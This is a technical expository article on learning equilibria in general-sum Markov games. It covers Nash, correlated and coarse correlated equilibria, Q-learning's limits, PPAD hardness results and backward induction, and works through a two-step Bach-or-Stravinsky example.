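# Learning equilibria in general-sum Markov games: Nash Q-learning, V-learning and their sample complexity

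## Markov games, values and equilibria

A Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game, models several agents acting in one environment over a series of steps. At each step, all agents choose actions simultaneously, and the current state and their combined actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. With only one agent, the model is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, and with only one state and one step, it is the payoff-matrix game of textbook game theory. In a general-sum game, the agents' rewards can be related in any way, so agents may be rivals, partners or, more often, a mix of both.

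A single agent can look for the best policy, the rule of behaviour that earns the most reward. Several agents usually can't, because how well a policy does depends on what the others do. The game-theoretic goal is instead an equilibrium, a combination of policies from which no agent gains by departing on its own. In the learning problem, the agents don't know the rewards or transition probabilities in advance and must find an equilibrium by playing. In self-play, all of them run the same prescribed algorithm, and its sample complexity is the amount of play it needs.

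Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games in 1953. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, his games had two players with exactly opposed interests, finitely many states and actions, and some chance of ending at every step. Shapley proved that every such game has a value and that both players have optimal strategies that are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. Fink later extended the existence of stationary equilibria to more players and general rewards, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) recount in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. Littman brought the model into reinforcement learning in 1994 with *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which proposed it as a way for learning programs to cope with other learning programs but covered only two players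 with opposed interests. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman observed that Shapley's results came before Markov decision processes (1957), which makes the single-agent model a restriction of the multi-agent one. Littman also doubted that the general-sum case "can be meaningfully solved".

### The model and a small example

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines finite-horizon Markov games in notation that much of this literature shares. There are $m$ agents, $S$ states and $H$ steps in an episode. Agent $i$ has $A_i$ actions, and $A$ is the largest $A_i$. A joint action $\boldsymbol{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ contains one action from each agent, so each state has $A_1 \times \dots \times A_m$ joint actions. This number grows quickly with $m$, and ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. If the agents play $\boldsymbol{a}$ in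 state $s$ at step $h$, agent $i$ receives a reward $r_{i,h}(s, \boldsymbol{a})$ between 0 and 1, and the environment draws the next state from a distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s, \boldsymbol{a})$. Rewards and transitions may change from step to step, which is why nearly every symbol has a subscript $h$.

Each episode starts in a fixed state $s_1$ and lasts $H$ steps. At each step, every agent sees the full current state, all agents act at once, each receives its own reward, and the environment moves to the next state. Games with hidden information, such as card games with concealed hands, need a different model.

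Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, use a game with two players and two steps that is small enough to solve by hand. At step 1 only player 1 has a choice. It can stop, which pays it 5/4 and ends the matter, or enter, which pays nothing by itself and leads to a state where both players play Bach or Stravinsky. In that old matrix game two people want to go to a concert together but favour different composers:

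| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |

The first number in each pair is player 1's payoff. Player 2 has no move at step 1, so its payoff when player 1 stops doesn't affect either player's decisions. The game fits the formal model if player 2 has a single dummy action at step 1, "stop" leads to an empty final state, and all payoffs are halved so that they lie between 0 and 1. Halving doesn't change either player's preferences, so we can use the original payoffs.

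### Policies and values

A Markov policy for agent $i$ gives the probability $\pi_{i,h}(a_i \mid s)$ of taking action $a_i$ in state $s$ at step $h$. A stationary policy is a Markov policy that does not depend on $h$. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far in the episode, including the other agents' actions. This lets an agent threaten to punish others, for example by cooperating until someone defects and then never cooperating again.

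Whether the agents randomize independently matters just as much. Jin and colleagues model this with a random sample $\omega$, drawn once at the start of the episode. Each agent's action is a function of $\omega$ and the history. In a product policy, $\omega$ consists of independent parts, one for each agent, and each agent sees only its own part. In a correlated policy, all the agents use the same $\omega$. For example, if both concert-goers see the same fair coin toss and play Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, they always match. If each tosses a separate fair coin, they mismatch half the time. No pair of independent coins, even biased ones, would let them always match while splitting evenly between Bach and Stravinsky.

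The value of a joint policy $\pi$ to agent $i$, from state $s$ at step $h$, is the total reward it can expect from there to the end of the episode:

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_{i,t}(s_t, \boldsymbol{a}_t) \,\middle|\, s_h = s\right].$$

The Q-function $Q_{i,h}^{\pi}(s, \boldsymbol{a})$ is the same quantity with the joint action at step $h$ fixed to $\boldsymbol{a}$ and the policy taking over afterwards. For Markov policies the two determine each other by working backwards from the end, starting with $V_{i,H+1}^{\pi} = 0$:

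$$Q_{i,h}^{\pi}(s, \boldsymbol{a}) = r_{i,h}(s, \boldsymbol{a}) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s, \boldsymbol{a})\, V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s'), \qquad V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{\boldsymbol{a}} \pi_h(\boldsymbol{a} \mid s)\, Q_{i,h}^{\pi}(s, \boldsymbol{a}).$$

These are the Bellman equations. In a Markov game, $Q$ takes a joint action as its argument because an agent's reward and the next state depend on all the agents' actions. For a fixed state and step, the agents' Q-values for all the joint actions form a one-shot game, called the stage game. In the example, the stage game at step 2 is the payoff table above. At step 1, player 1's Q-value for stopping is 5/4, and its Q-value for entering is player 1's value at the second state, which depends on how both players will play there.

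### Best responses and the equilibrium gap

Suppose everyone except agent $i$ sticks to the joint policy $\pi_{-i}$. Agent $i$'s best response is the policy that earns it the most under that assumption, and $V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1)$ denotes what it earns. The deviating agent plays with its own private randomness and gives up its view of the shared $\omega$. If the others' policies are Markov, agent $i$ is back in an ordinary Markov decision process with the other agents folded into the environment, and it always has a Markov best response, as in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021). Backward induction finds it. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the recursion:

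$$V_{i,h}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s) = \max_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{a}_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i,h}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[ r_{i,h}(s, \boldsymbol{a}) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s, \boldsymbol{a})\, V_{i,h+1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s') \right].$$

Against opponents who hold grudges, the best response may have to keep track of the history too.

The equilibrium gap is the most that any agent could gain by deviating:

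$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \max_{i}\left( V_{i,1}^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1) - V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1) \right).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a product policy with a gap of zero, and an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is one with a gap of at most ε. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) differs only in that it need not be a product policy, so the agents may share randomness.

A correlated equilibrium (CE) has to withstand a stronger kind of deviation. Picture a trusted mediator who draws the joint action and privately tells each agent its own part. An agent considering a CCE deviation has to decide before hearing anything, and then plays a policy of its own. An agent considering a CE deviation hears its recommended action first and can then swap it for another. Formally, the deviation is a set of maps $\phi_i$ that take the history and the recommended action to a replacement, and the gap becomes

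$$\max_{i}\, \max_{\phi_i} \left( V_{i,1}^{(\phi_i \diamond \pi_i) \odot \pi_{-i}}(s_1) - V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1) \right),$$

where $\phi_i \diamond \pi_i$ is agent $i$'s policy with the swaps applied and the symbol $\odot$ means that it still shares its randomness with the others. The recommendation is a clue to what the others are about to do, so this freedom is worth at least as much as the freedom to ignore it. Every CE is therefore a CCE. In a product policy the clue is worthless, since an agent's own draw carries no information about anyone else's, and so every Nash equilibrium is a CE. Jin and colleagues prove both inclusions for Markov games.

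The example game has CCEs that are not CEs. Let a shared draw pick one of these plans:

| Probability | Player 1's instructions | Player 2's instructions | Player 1 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Stop (Stravinsky if play went on) | Stravinsky | 5/4 |
| 3/8 | Enter, then Bach | Bach | 2 |
| 1/8 | Enter, then Stravinsky | Bach | 0 |

The plan is a CCE because neither player gains by committing in advance to ignore its recommendations. Obeying earns player 1 an average of 11/8. Always stopping would earn it 5/4. Always entering and playing Bach would earn 1, because player 2 plays Bach half the time, and always entering and playing Stravinsky would earn 1/2. In the second state, player 2 earns 3/8 on average by obeying and 1/4 by always playing Stravinsky. But the plan is not a CE. If player 1 follows its recommendation to enter and is then told to play Stravinsky, it knows that player 2 is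 about to play Bach. Swapping to Bach raises its payoff from 0 to 2, a gain of 1/4 on average. Without the option to stop, CCE and CE would agree here, because in a one-shot game with two actions each, "always play Bach" differs from obedience only when the recommendation was Stravinsky, so it is the same deviation as the swap.

*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the three equilibrium notions as coinciding in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. This is true in the following sense. Suppose a CCE is worth $v$ to player 1, and each player runs its own half with private randomness. Player 1 can't earn more than $v$ against player 2's half, and player 2 can't hold player 1 below $v$ against player 1's half. The halves are therefore optimal against each other and form a Nash equilibrium. With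 general rewards this argument fails, and even the Nash equilibria of one game can have different values, as *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) notes. These differences in value cause considerable difficulty later.

Oddly, these definitions compare values from the starting state only. In the example, suppose player 1 stops, planning to play Bach had it entered, while player 2 plans to play Stravinsky. Entering would earn player 1 at most 1, so stopping is a best response, and player 2 never gets to move. This is a Nash equilibrium, although both players would want to change their plans for the second state if they reached it. Deng and colleagues use the stricter Markov perfect equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by deviating, whatever state play starts from. Solving a game backwards from the last step, as in the next few paragraphs, gives policies that meet this stricter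 standard.

### Solving the example

In the second state, both players choosing Bach is an equilibrium, since a mismatch gives both players 0, and player 1 gets 2. Both choosing Stravinsky is also an equilibrium, in which player 1 gets 1. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomizes to make the other indifferent. If player 1 plays Bach with probability $p$, player 2 gets $p$ on average from Bach and $2(1-p)$ from Stravinsky, and these are equal when $p = 2/3$. By the same reasoning, player 2 plays Bach with probability 1/3. The players then match only 4/9 of the time, and each gets 2/3 on average, which is less than either would get from matching on Bach or on Stravinsky.

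The shared fair coin gives each player an expected payoff of $(2 + 1)/2 = 3/2$. It is a correlated equilibrium because a player who hears "Bach" knows that the other has heard "Bach" too, so switching would give it a payoff of 0.

Now go back to step 1, where player 1 compares 5/4 with the value of entering.

| Play in the second state | Worth to player 1 | Worth to player 2 | Player 1's first move |
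|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Bach (Nash) | 2 | 1 | Enter |
| Both play Stravinsky (Nash) | 1 | 2 | Stop |
| Both randomize independently (Nash) | 2/3 | 2/3 | Stop |
| Fair coin picks the match (CE) | 3/2 | 3/2 | Enter |

Player 1 enters if it expects Bach or the coin, and stops otherwise. Even with perfect knowledge of every payoff, a learner would have four candidate values for the second state, and the right action at step 1 depends on which it uses. Finding even one Nash equilibrium of a general matrix game is also PPAD-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

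Anagnostides and colleagues built the example to show that it matters when agents hear their recommendations. In the CE defined above, the mediator reveals them one step at a time, so player 1 has to decide whether to enter before it knows the result of the coin flip. If the mediator instead gives each player its complete policy before play starts, player 1 already knows its recommended action in the second state when it makes that decision. If the action is Bach, it enters and gets 2. If it is Stravinsky, it stops and gets 5/4, where entering would have given it 1. Its average payoff is 13/8, which is 1/8 more than it gets by obeying, so the coin flip is not a normal-form correlated equilibrium, the more demanding kind in which players receive their full policies in advance. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) calls the step-by-step version extensive-form CE and the weak version,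 in which a deviator commits before hearing any recommendation, normal-form CCE. It also proves that every ε-approximate extensive-form CE is an ε-approximate normal-form CCE. In the learning literature, "correlated equilibrium" nearly always means the step-by-step version.

### Q-learning, and what other learners do to it

For a single agent the learning problem has a famously simple solution, Q-learning, which Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, credit to Watkins and Dayan's 1992 paper. The agent keeps a table with an estimate $Q_h(s, a)$ for each step, state and action. Whenever it takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, receives $r$ and lands in $s'$, it adjusts one entry:

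$$Q_h(s, a) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, Q_h(s, a) + \alpha \left[ r + \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s', a') \right].$$

The term in square brackets is the target, a new estimate of the action's value that adds the reward just received to the estimated value of the best continuation. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because it samples next states from them. According to Littman, the table converges to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and blends in new estimates slowly enough.

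If two agents each run this rule on their own actions, the convergence guarantee no longer holds. Suppose that in the example's second state player 2 currently plays Bach with probability $q$. Player 1's correct table entries are then $2q$ for Bach and $1 - q$ for Stravinsky. Bach is the better action if $q$ is above 1/3, and entering beats stopping only if $q$ is above 5/8. While player 2 is still learning, $q$ changes, and a drop from 0.7 to 0.6 is enough to change player 1's correct first move from "enter" to "stop", even though the game is the same. Player 1's table meanwhile averages over targets generated under player 2's past policies, most of which it no longer plays. The convergence proof requires targets from a fixed distribution, but player 2's learning keeps changing that distribution.

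The max in Q-learning is also a problem because it picks one action, which makes the resulting policy deterministic. In some games, such as rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can exploit any deterministic policy. Littman tested this on a toy soccer game played by two agents on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained policies for a million steps, froze them, and then trained a fresh Q-learning opponent to beat each one. Both Q-learning policies won 0% of their games against these challengers, while two policies trained with a variant that replaces the max with the best worst-case mixture of actions won 35.0% and 37.5%. One of the Q-learners, trained against a copy of itself, had won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-built one, which Littman attributed partly to luck. The other, trained against the random opponent, had won 99.4% of its games against that opponent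 but only 26.1% against the hand-built one. This is one small zero-sum game, and the worst-case policies fell short of the 50% they should have reached, a sign that a million steps were not enough for them. Still, a policy that loses every game to an opponent trained against it is far from equilibrium, and win rates against a few fixed opponents would not have revealed this.

Indexing the table by joint actions solves half of this problem. When each of player 1's entries refers to a pair of actions, the game fixes the corresponding reward and transition probabilities, whatever policy player 2 follows. The max is still a problem because player 1 doesn't control the joint action at the next state, so it can't simply take the largest entry there. The max has to be replaced by a definition of the next state's value that accounts for both players' choices.

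### Episodes and transitions

Chen and colleagues measure a learning algorithm by its sample complexity, the amount of data it needs before its error falls below ε with high probability. For learning an equilibrium, the natural error is the equilibrium gap. The unit of data depends on how the learner gets the data.

In online learning, the agents collect data by playing episodes that start from $s_1$ and run for $H$ steps. At each step they observe one transition, which is a joint action and the next state it leads to, so an episode yields $H$ transitions. The agents only get data about the states they reach. If, early in training, player 1 settles on stopping, the agents learn nothing more about Bach or Stravinsky, including whether stopping was a mistake. Learners therefore have to explore, which takes many episodes. If player 1 enters one time in ten and both players then choose at random,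 any particular pair of concert choices turns up about once in 40 episodes.

A generative model is a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state, step and joint action the learner names. The learner therefore doesn't need to explore, and the remaining question is how many samples it needs for an accurate answer. But this approach requires such a simulator, and one party has to choose the actions of all the agents.

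Bounds for learning through play are usually stated in episodes, while bounds for generative models are stated in single transitions, so the two can't be compared directly. Each episode has $H$ transitions, so a bound of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes equals $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. The number of agents doesn't affect the conversion, because a transition counts once however many agents take part.

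## Choosing which equilibrium to look for

Anyone designing a learning algorithm first has to choose a type of equilibrium for it to learn (Nash, CE or CCE) and a class of policies to express that equilibrium in, such as Markov or stationary policies. A poor choice of either can make the problem intractable, however much data the agents collect.

Much of the choice depends on which equilibria can be computed efficiently when the game is known. If we know every reward and transition probability, we can simulate the game and run a learning algorithm in the simulation, so an efficient learning algorithm would also compute equilibria of known games efficiently. A kind of equilibrium that can't be computed efficiently therefore can't be learned efficiently either.

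### Why Nash is hard with a single state

Take a game with one state and one step, which is just a payoff table, and let $\sigma(\boldsymbol{a})$ be the probability of joint action $\boldsymbol{a}$. A CCE is any distribution that satisfies

$$\sum_{\boldsymbol{a}} \sigma(\boldsymbol{a}) \left[ r_i(a_i', \boldsymbol{a}_{-i}) - r_i(\boldsymbol{a}) \right] \le 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every action } a_i'.$$

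These constraints are linear in the unknowns $\sigma(\boldsymbol{a})$ because the payoffs are known, so linear programming can solve them in time polynomial in the size of the table. A CE must satisfy more constraints, one for each pair of recommended action and replacement, but these are also linear.

A Nash equilibrium must also be a product policy. With two agents this means $\sigma(a_1, a_2) = x(a_1)\,y(a_2)$, so the constraints now contain products of unknowns, and the solutions need not form a convex set, which linear programming requires. In the concert game, (Bach, Bach) and (Stravinsky, Stravinsky) are both Nash equilibria, but the fair coin, which lies halfway between them, is not.

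That rules out one method. The evidence that no other method is fast comes from the complexity class PPAD, which contains search problems whose solutions always exist but may be hard to find. Its model problem, End of the Line, uses an enormous directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a small circuit computes any node's neighbours. Given one node where a path starts, we have to find another node where a path starts or ends. The path must stop somewhere, so an answer exists, but following it may take exponentially many steps.

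Games are connected to the End of the Line problem because equilibrium probabilities can encode arithmetic. In the concert game's mixed equilibrium, player 1 plays Bach with probability 2/3 because that leaves player 2 indifferent. If player 2 earned $x$ instead of 2 for matching on Stravinsky, the probability would be $x/(1+x)$. The hardness proofs combine many small games of this sort. According to the lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the result is a two-player game in which every Nash equilibrium simulates, gate by gate, the circuits of an End of the Line problem. A fast method for finding an equilibrium would therefore also solve the End of the Line problem quickly.

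Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this first for games with four or more players. Others soon extended it to three players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) proved it for two, a case that had looked easier. Accepting an approximate answer helps only a little. For two players, the problem is still PPAD-hard when the permitted error shrinks polynomially with the number of actions $A$. For a constant error, an algorithm runs in time $A^{O(\log A)}$, which is slower than polynomial but far from exponential. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that essentially no faster algorithm exists if End of the Line takes exponential time. With many players, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a constant error. Anagnostides and colleagues quote a result that it is hard for any constant error below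 1/12 in games where every player has two actions and interacts with at most three others.

These are worst-case results, and solvers often do well on small tables. But a general-purpose learning algorithm for Nash equilibria has to solve such a table in every state, so it faces the same worst case. Extra states and steps don't make the problem fundamentally harder as long as the horizon is finite. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, note that finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite-horizon Markov game is polynomially equivalent to finding one of a matrix game.

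### Where Nash is within reach

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1 can find the mixed strategy with the best worst case by solving a linear program. Working backwards through the steps and solving one such program for each state gives a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. If the game has no last step and instead discounts future rewards, we can repeat the backward step until the values settle, which happens quickly unless the discount factor is very close to 1. But Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, list the precise complexity of computing exactly optimal stationary strategies as open.

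The other important exception allows any number of agents. Song, Mei and Bai, in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy that tracks every agent's incentives. If two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ only in what agent $i$ does, then

$$\Phi(\pi') - \Phi(\pi) = V_{i,1}^{\pi'}(s_1) - V_{i,1}^{\pi}(s_1).$$

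The obvious case is a team that shares one reward, where $\Phi$ is the common value. A potential can also exist when the agents' interests differ. The concert game on its own has a potential of 2 when the players match, 1 when each goes to their own favourite, and 0 when each goes to the other's. When one player switches alone, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in the potential.

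The two-step example game, however, is not a potential game. Suppose player 1 initially stops and player 2 plans to play Bach. Player 1 switches to entering and playing Bach, and gains 3/4. Player 2 switches to Stravinsky and loses 1. Player 1 goes back to stopping and gains 5/4. Player 2 goes back to Bach, which changes no payoffs because play never gets that far. Both players are back to their original strategies, so the changes in $\Phi$ would have to add up to zero, but they add up to 1. A potential in every state is therefore not enough, and using this exception requires checking the whole game.

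When the potential exists, agents can climb it one at a time. Nash-CA (for "coordinate ascent"), the algorithm of Song, Mei and Bai, starts from any deterministic joint policy and repeats these steps:

1. Play the current joint policy for about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and average each agent's total reward.
2. For each agent in turn, freeze the others. The agent now faces an ordinary Markov decision process. It runs a single-agent exploration algorithm for about $H^3SA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which produces a new deterministic policy.
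3. Play that policy against the frozen others for another $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to estimate how much the agent would gain by switching.
4. If the largest estimated gain is above $\varepsilon/2$, let that one agent switch and go back to the start. Otherwise stop.

The estimates are accurate enough that an agent who switches really gains at least $\varepsilon/4$, and each switch raises $\Phi$ by the same amount. If $\Phi$ lies between 0 and $\Phi_{\max}$, there can be at most $4\Phi_{\max}/\varepsilon$ switches. When the algorithm stops, no agent has more than ε to gain, so the policy is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. Multiplying the number of rounds by the cost of a round gives, for small ε,

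$$\frac{\Phi_{\max} H^3 S \sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^3} \text{ episodes},$$

where $\Phi_{\max}$ is at most $mH$. The bound contains the sum of the action counts where a joint-action table would need their product. For ten agents with ten actions each, that is 100 instead of ten billion. The price is a factor $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$, which in this example matters only if ε is around $10^{-8}$ or less. The best lower bound in the same paper, for deterministic equilibria of games with a shared reward, is $H^2 \sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$, so some of the cost may be avoidable.

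Nash-CA requires agents to take turns learning while the others' policies stay fixed. Policy-gradient methods let all agents update at once, but their known bounds are worse in ε. In *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026) improve the dependence from $1/\varepsilon^6$ in earlier work to $1/\varepsilon^4$ with a generative model, and prove $1/\varepsilon^5$ for learning from play. Their setting also covers objectives other than summed rewards. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies games that have a potential only up to an error α, and describes finite-time guarantees for genuinely independent learners as considerably harder to get than convergence.

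Neither exception helps with an arbitrary general-sum game, and Nash-CA does not choose well among equilibria. In the concert game, the algorithm ends with both players at Bach or both at Stravinsky, depending on where it started and which player switched first.

### Backward induction needs a last step

For general games with a finite horizon, CCE and CE are the tractable targets, and backward induction computes them. At the last step $H$, the stage game in each state is the reward table. A linear program finds a CCE of this game, which gives each agent's value in that state. The method then works back to step 1, at each step adding the expected values from the next step to the rewards and solving the resulting stage games. This takes at most $SH$ linear programs.

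The result is a CCE of the whole game, by backward induction. Suppose no agent can gain by deviating from step $h+1$ onwards. An agent that deviates at step $h$ then gets at most the reward for its chosen action plus the recorded value of the state it lands in. This sum is its payoff in the stage game, where the CCE constraints ensure that no fixed action does better on average than following the recommendations. So the agent can't gain from step $h$ onwards either. The same argument works for CE.

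Many reinforcement learning models have no last step and weight a reward $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Since the game is the same at every step, it seems natural to look for a stationary policy, which uses one table of action probabilities for all time. A single agent always has an optimal stationary policy and can find a nearly optimal one efficiently. By Fink's theorem, games with several agents also have stationary Nash equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, so stationary CCEs exist too.

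Finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved this in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* for two-player games with a discount factor of 1/2 and constant error, when the equilibrium must hold from every state. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford independently proved hardness for games with many players. Every CE is a CCE, so finding a stationary CE is at least as hard.

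Dropping stationarity removes the difficulty. With a discount factor of 1/2 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, everything after the eleventh step is worth at most 1/2048, or about 0.0005. We can cut the game off there, run backward induction, and let the agents do anything afterwards. This routine computation gives an approximate CCE with eleven tables instead of one. In contrast, Hansen and Nie show that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium with error below about 0.0006 is PPAD-hard even when players take turns, and nobody knows how to do it in polynomial time.

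The difficulty comes from cycles. If play can go from state X to state Y and back, the stage game at X depends on the policy at Y, which depends on the stage game at Y, which depends on the policy at X. If the game has a last step, we can start there and work backward. But a stationary policy has to satisfy all these conditions at once, which is a fixed-point problem, like finding a Nash equilibrium.

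### Turn-based games and the collapse to Nash

Both 2022 hardness proofs use turn-based games, in which only one player has a real choice in each state. Over a finite horizon, even Nash equilibria of these games are easy to compute by backward induction, because the player whose turn it is just picks the best action at each step. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford show that non-stationary Nash equilibria of discounted turn-based games can also be computed in polynomial time if the effective horizon isn't too long, so the problem is hard only when the equilibrium must be stationary.

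The proofs encode a circuit as a game. Each variable in the circuit becomes a state, and its value is the probability that the player controlling that state takes action 1. Small groups of states have rewards and transitions that force these probabilities to approximately satisfy the circuit's gates. Because play can return to earlier states, the output of a gate can feed back into its own input, and finding a consistent assignment of values is as hard as the End-of-the-Line problem. The construction is fairly direct with a separate player for each state. To make it work with two players, Daskalakis and colleagues had to rearrange the circuit so that the rewards one player gets for different gates don't conflict.

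In a turn-based game, finding a stationary CCE is no easier than finding a stationary Nash equilibrium. Only one player's action matters in each state, so correlation between the players' actions doesn't affect the values or the gains from deviating. Replacing a stationary CCE with independent policies that have the same individual probabilities therefore gives a stationary Nash equilibrium.

Stationary CCEs can also be hard to compute in games where correlation is useful. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) shows this using games with a single controller, in which both players' actions affect the rewards in every state but only one player's actions affect which state comes next. CCEs of such games need not collapse to Nash equilibria.

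The reduction starts from the Pure-Circuit problem in *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas and Hollender, 2022). Each node of a circuit gets the value 0, 1 or "undetermined". The gates are NOT, OR and PURIFY, which turns one input into two outputs, at least one of which must be 0 or 1. In the game, every node becomes a state where a controller C and a second player R each choose 0 or 1. R earns 1 for matching C's action. C earns 1 whenever R plays 1, whatever C does. We read the node as 1 if R plays 1 at least three quarters of the time and as 0 if R does so at most a quarter of the time.

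In a NOT gate from node $u$ to node $v$, for example, C's action 0 in the state for $v$ leads to the state for $u$, and action 1 leads to a final state worth 1/2 to C. The discount factor is 1/16, so the current reward makes up 15/16 of a state's value. If $u$ reads 0, its state is worth at most $15/16 \times 1/4 + 1/16 = 19/64$ to C. The final state is better, so C must play 1 at least 15/16 of the time. If R played 1 at most three quarters of the time, the two would match on at most 13/16 of visits. Always playing 1 would let R match on at least 15/16, and the discounting is too heavy for later rewards to make up the difference. So R plays 1 more than three quarters of the time, and $v$ reads 1. If $u$ reads 1, its state is worth at least 45/64 to C, and the same argument with the actions swapped shows that $v$ reads 0.

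A player can profit from these deviations without knowing the other's current action, so the weak constraints of a CCE are enough. The equilibria can still be correlated. In one that Farina and colleagues work out, C and R always match in some state, both playing 0 with probability 4/5 and both playing 1 with probability 1/5. If they randomized independently with the same probabilities, they would match only 17/25 of the time, and R would do better by always playing 0. The result holds for two players with two actions each and any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16.

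This result and the one from 2022 are unconditional at a constant error if the equilibrium must hold from every state. If it only has to hold on average over the starting states, a policy can fail in a few of them, which corresponds to leaving a few of the circuit's gates unsatisfied. The unconditional results then require an error that shrinks with the number of states, proportional to $1/S$ in the turn-based case and $1/S^2$ with a single controller. Hardness at a constant error depends on the open PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which says that satisfying all but some constant fraction of a circuit's gates is still PPAD-hard. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) shows that this fraction can't exceed 1/8 for Pure-Circuit with every node feeding one gate, the form that Farina and colleagues use, unless all of PPAD is easy.

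In single-controller games, the agents can also avoid the hardness while keeping stationary policies. They use a common seed once, at the start, to draw a complete stationary policy for each agent, and then stick to those policies. Farina and colleagues point out that standard no-regret learning finds a CCE of this kind efficiently. Such a CCE can correlate actions across states and visits, which a fresh draw at every visit can't do.

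### When agents see their whole policy in advance

The type of deviation matters too. The fair coin is a CE of the example game but not a normal-form CE, because player 1, if it knows its whole policy, gains 1/8 by stopping whenever that policy prescribes Stravinsky.

This breaks backward induction. The method records the value of entering as 3/2, the average of 2 and 1, but a player that has received its instruction knows which of the two to expect. Anagnostides and colleagues fix this by using a constant-expectation CE in each stage game, meaning a CE in which an agent's expected payoff from obeying is the same whatever it is told to do. The fair coin does not meet this condition. A constant-expectation CE always exists, because an agent that randomizes between actions in a Nash equilibrium must be indifferent between them, so every Nash equilibrium meets the condition.

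To find one, their algorithm tries every combination of the agents' payoffs on a grid. For each combination, it uses a linear program to look for a CE in which each agent's payoff from obeying any recommendation is within one grid step of the guessed payoff. The values then go into the stage games one step earlier, as in ordinary backward induction. The errors add up over the steps, so a final error of ε needs a grid spacing of $\varepsilon/H$. The mediator draws the recommendations for different states independently, so an agent that reads its entire policy learns nothing from its instructions for one state about the others' actions in another.

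The running time is $S(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(n)}$ for $n$ players, times a polynomial in the length of the input, so it is polynomial in everything except $n$. For an error of 0.1 over two steps, with total payoffs between 0 and 1, each agent has 21 grid values. The algorithm then solves at most 441 linear programs per state for two players, but could have to solve more than $10^{13}$ for ten. It is also centralized and requires the game as input. Nobody has yet turned it into a learning method.

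Anagnostides and colleagues also show that large improvements are unlikely if recommendations for different states must be independent. The problem is then PPAD-hard even with two steps, either with many players and an error proportional to $1/n$ or with three players and an exponentially small error. The many-player result applies to games with a short description, such as a payoff table for each pair of interacting players. It is an open question whether correlating recommendations across states avoids the hardness.

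### What a CCE does not promise

CCEs have become the standard target in general-sum games because they are so much easier to find than Nash equilibria. But a player who sees a CCE's recommendation before acting may gain by disobeying it, as in the previous section's example of a CCE that was not a CE. Agents that can see their recommendations before acting therefore need a CE or a Nash equilibrium. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes that people often misread the theory as saying that no-regret self-play reaches correlated equilibria, when it reaches coarse correlated ones.

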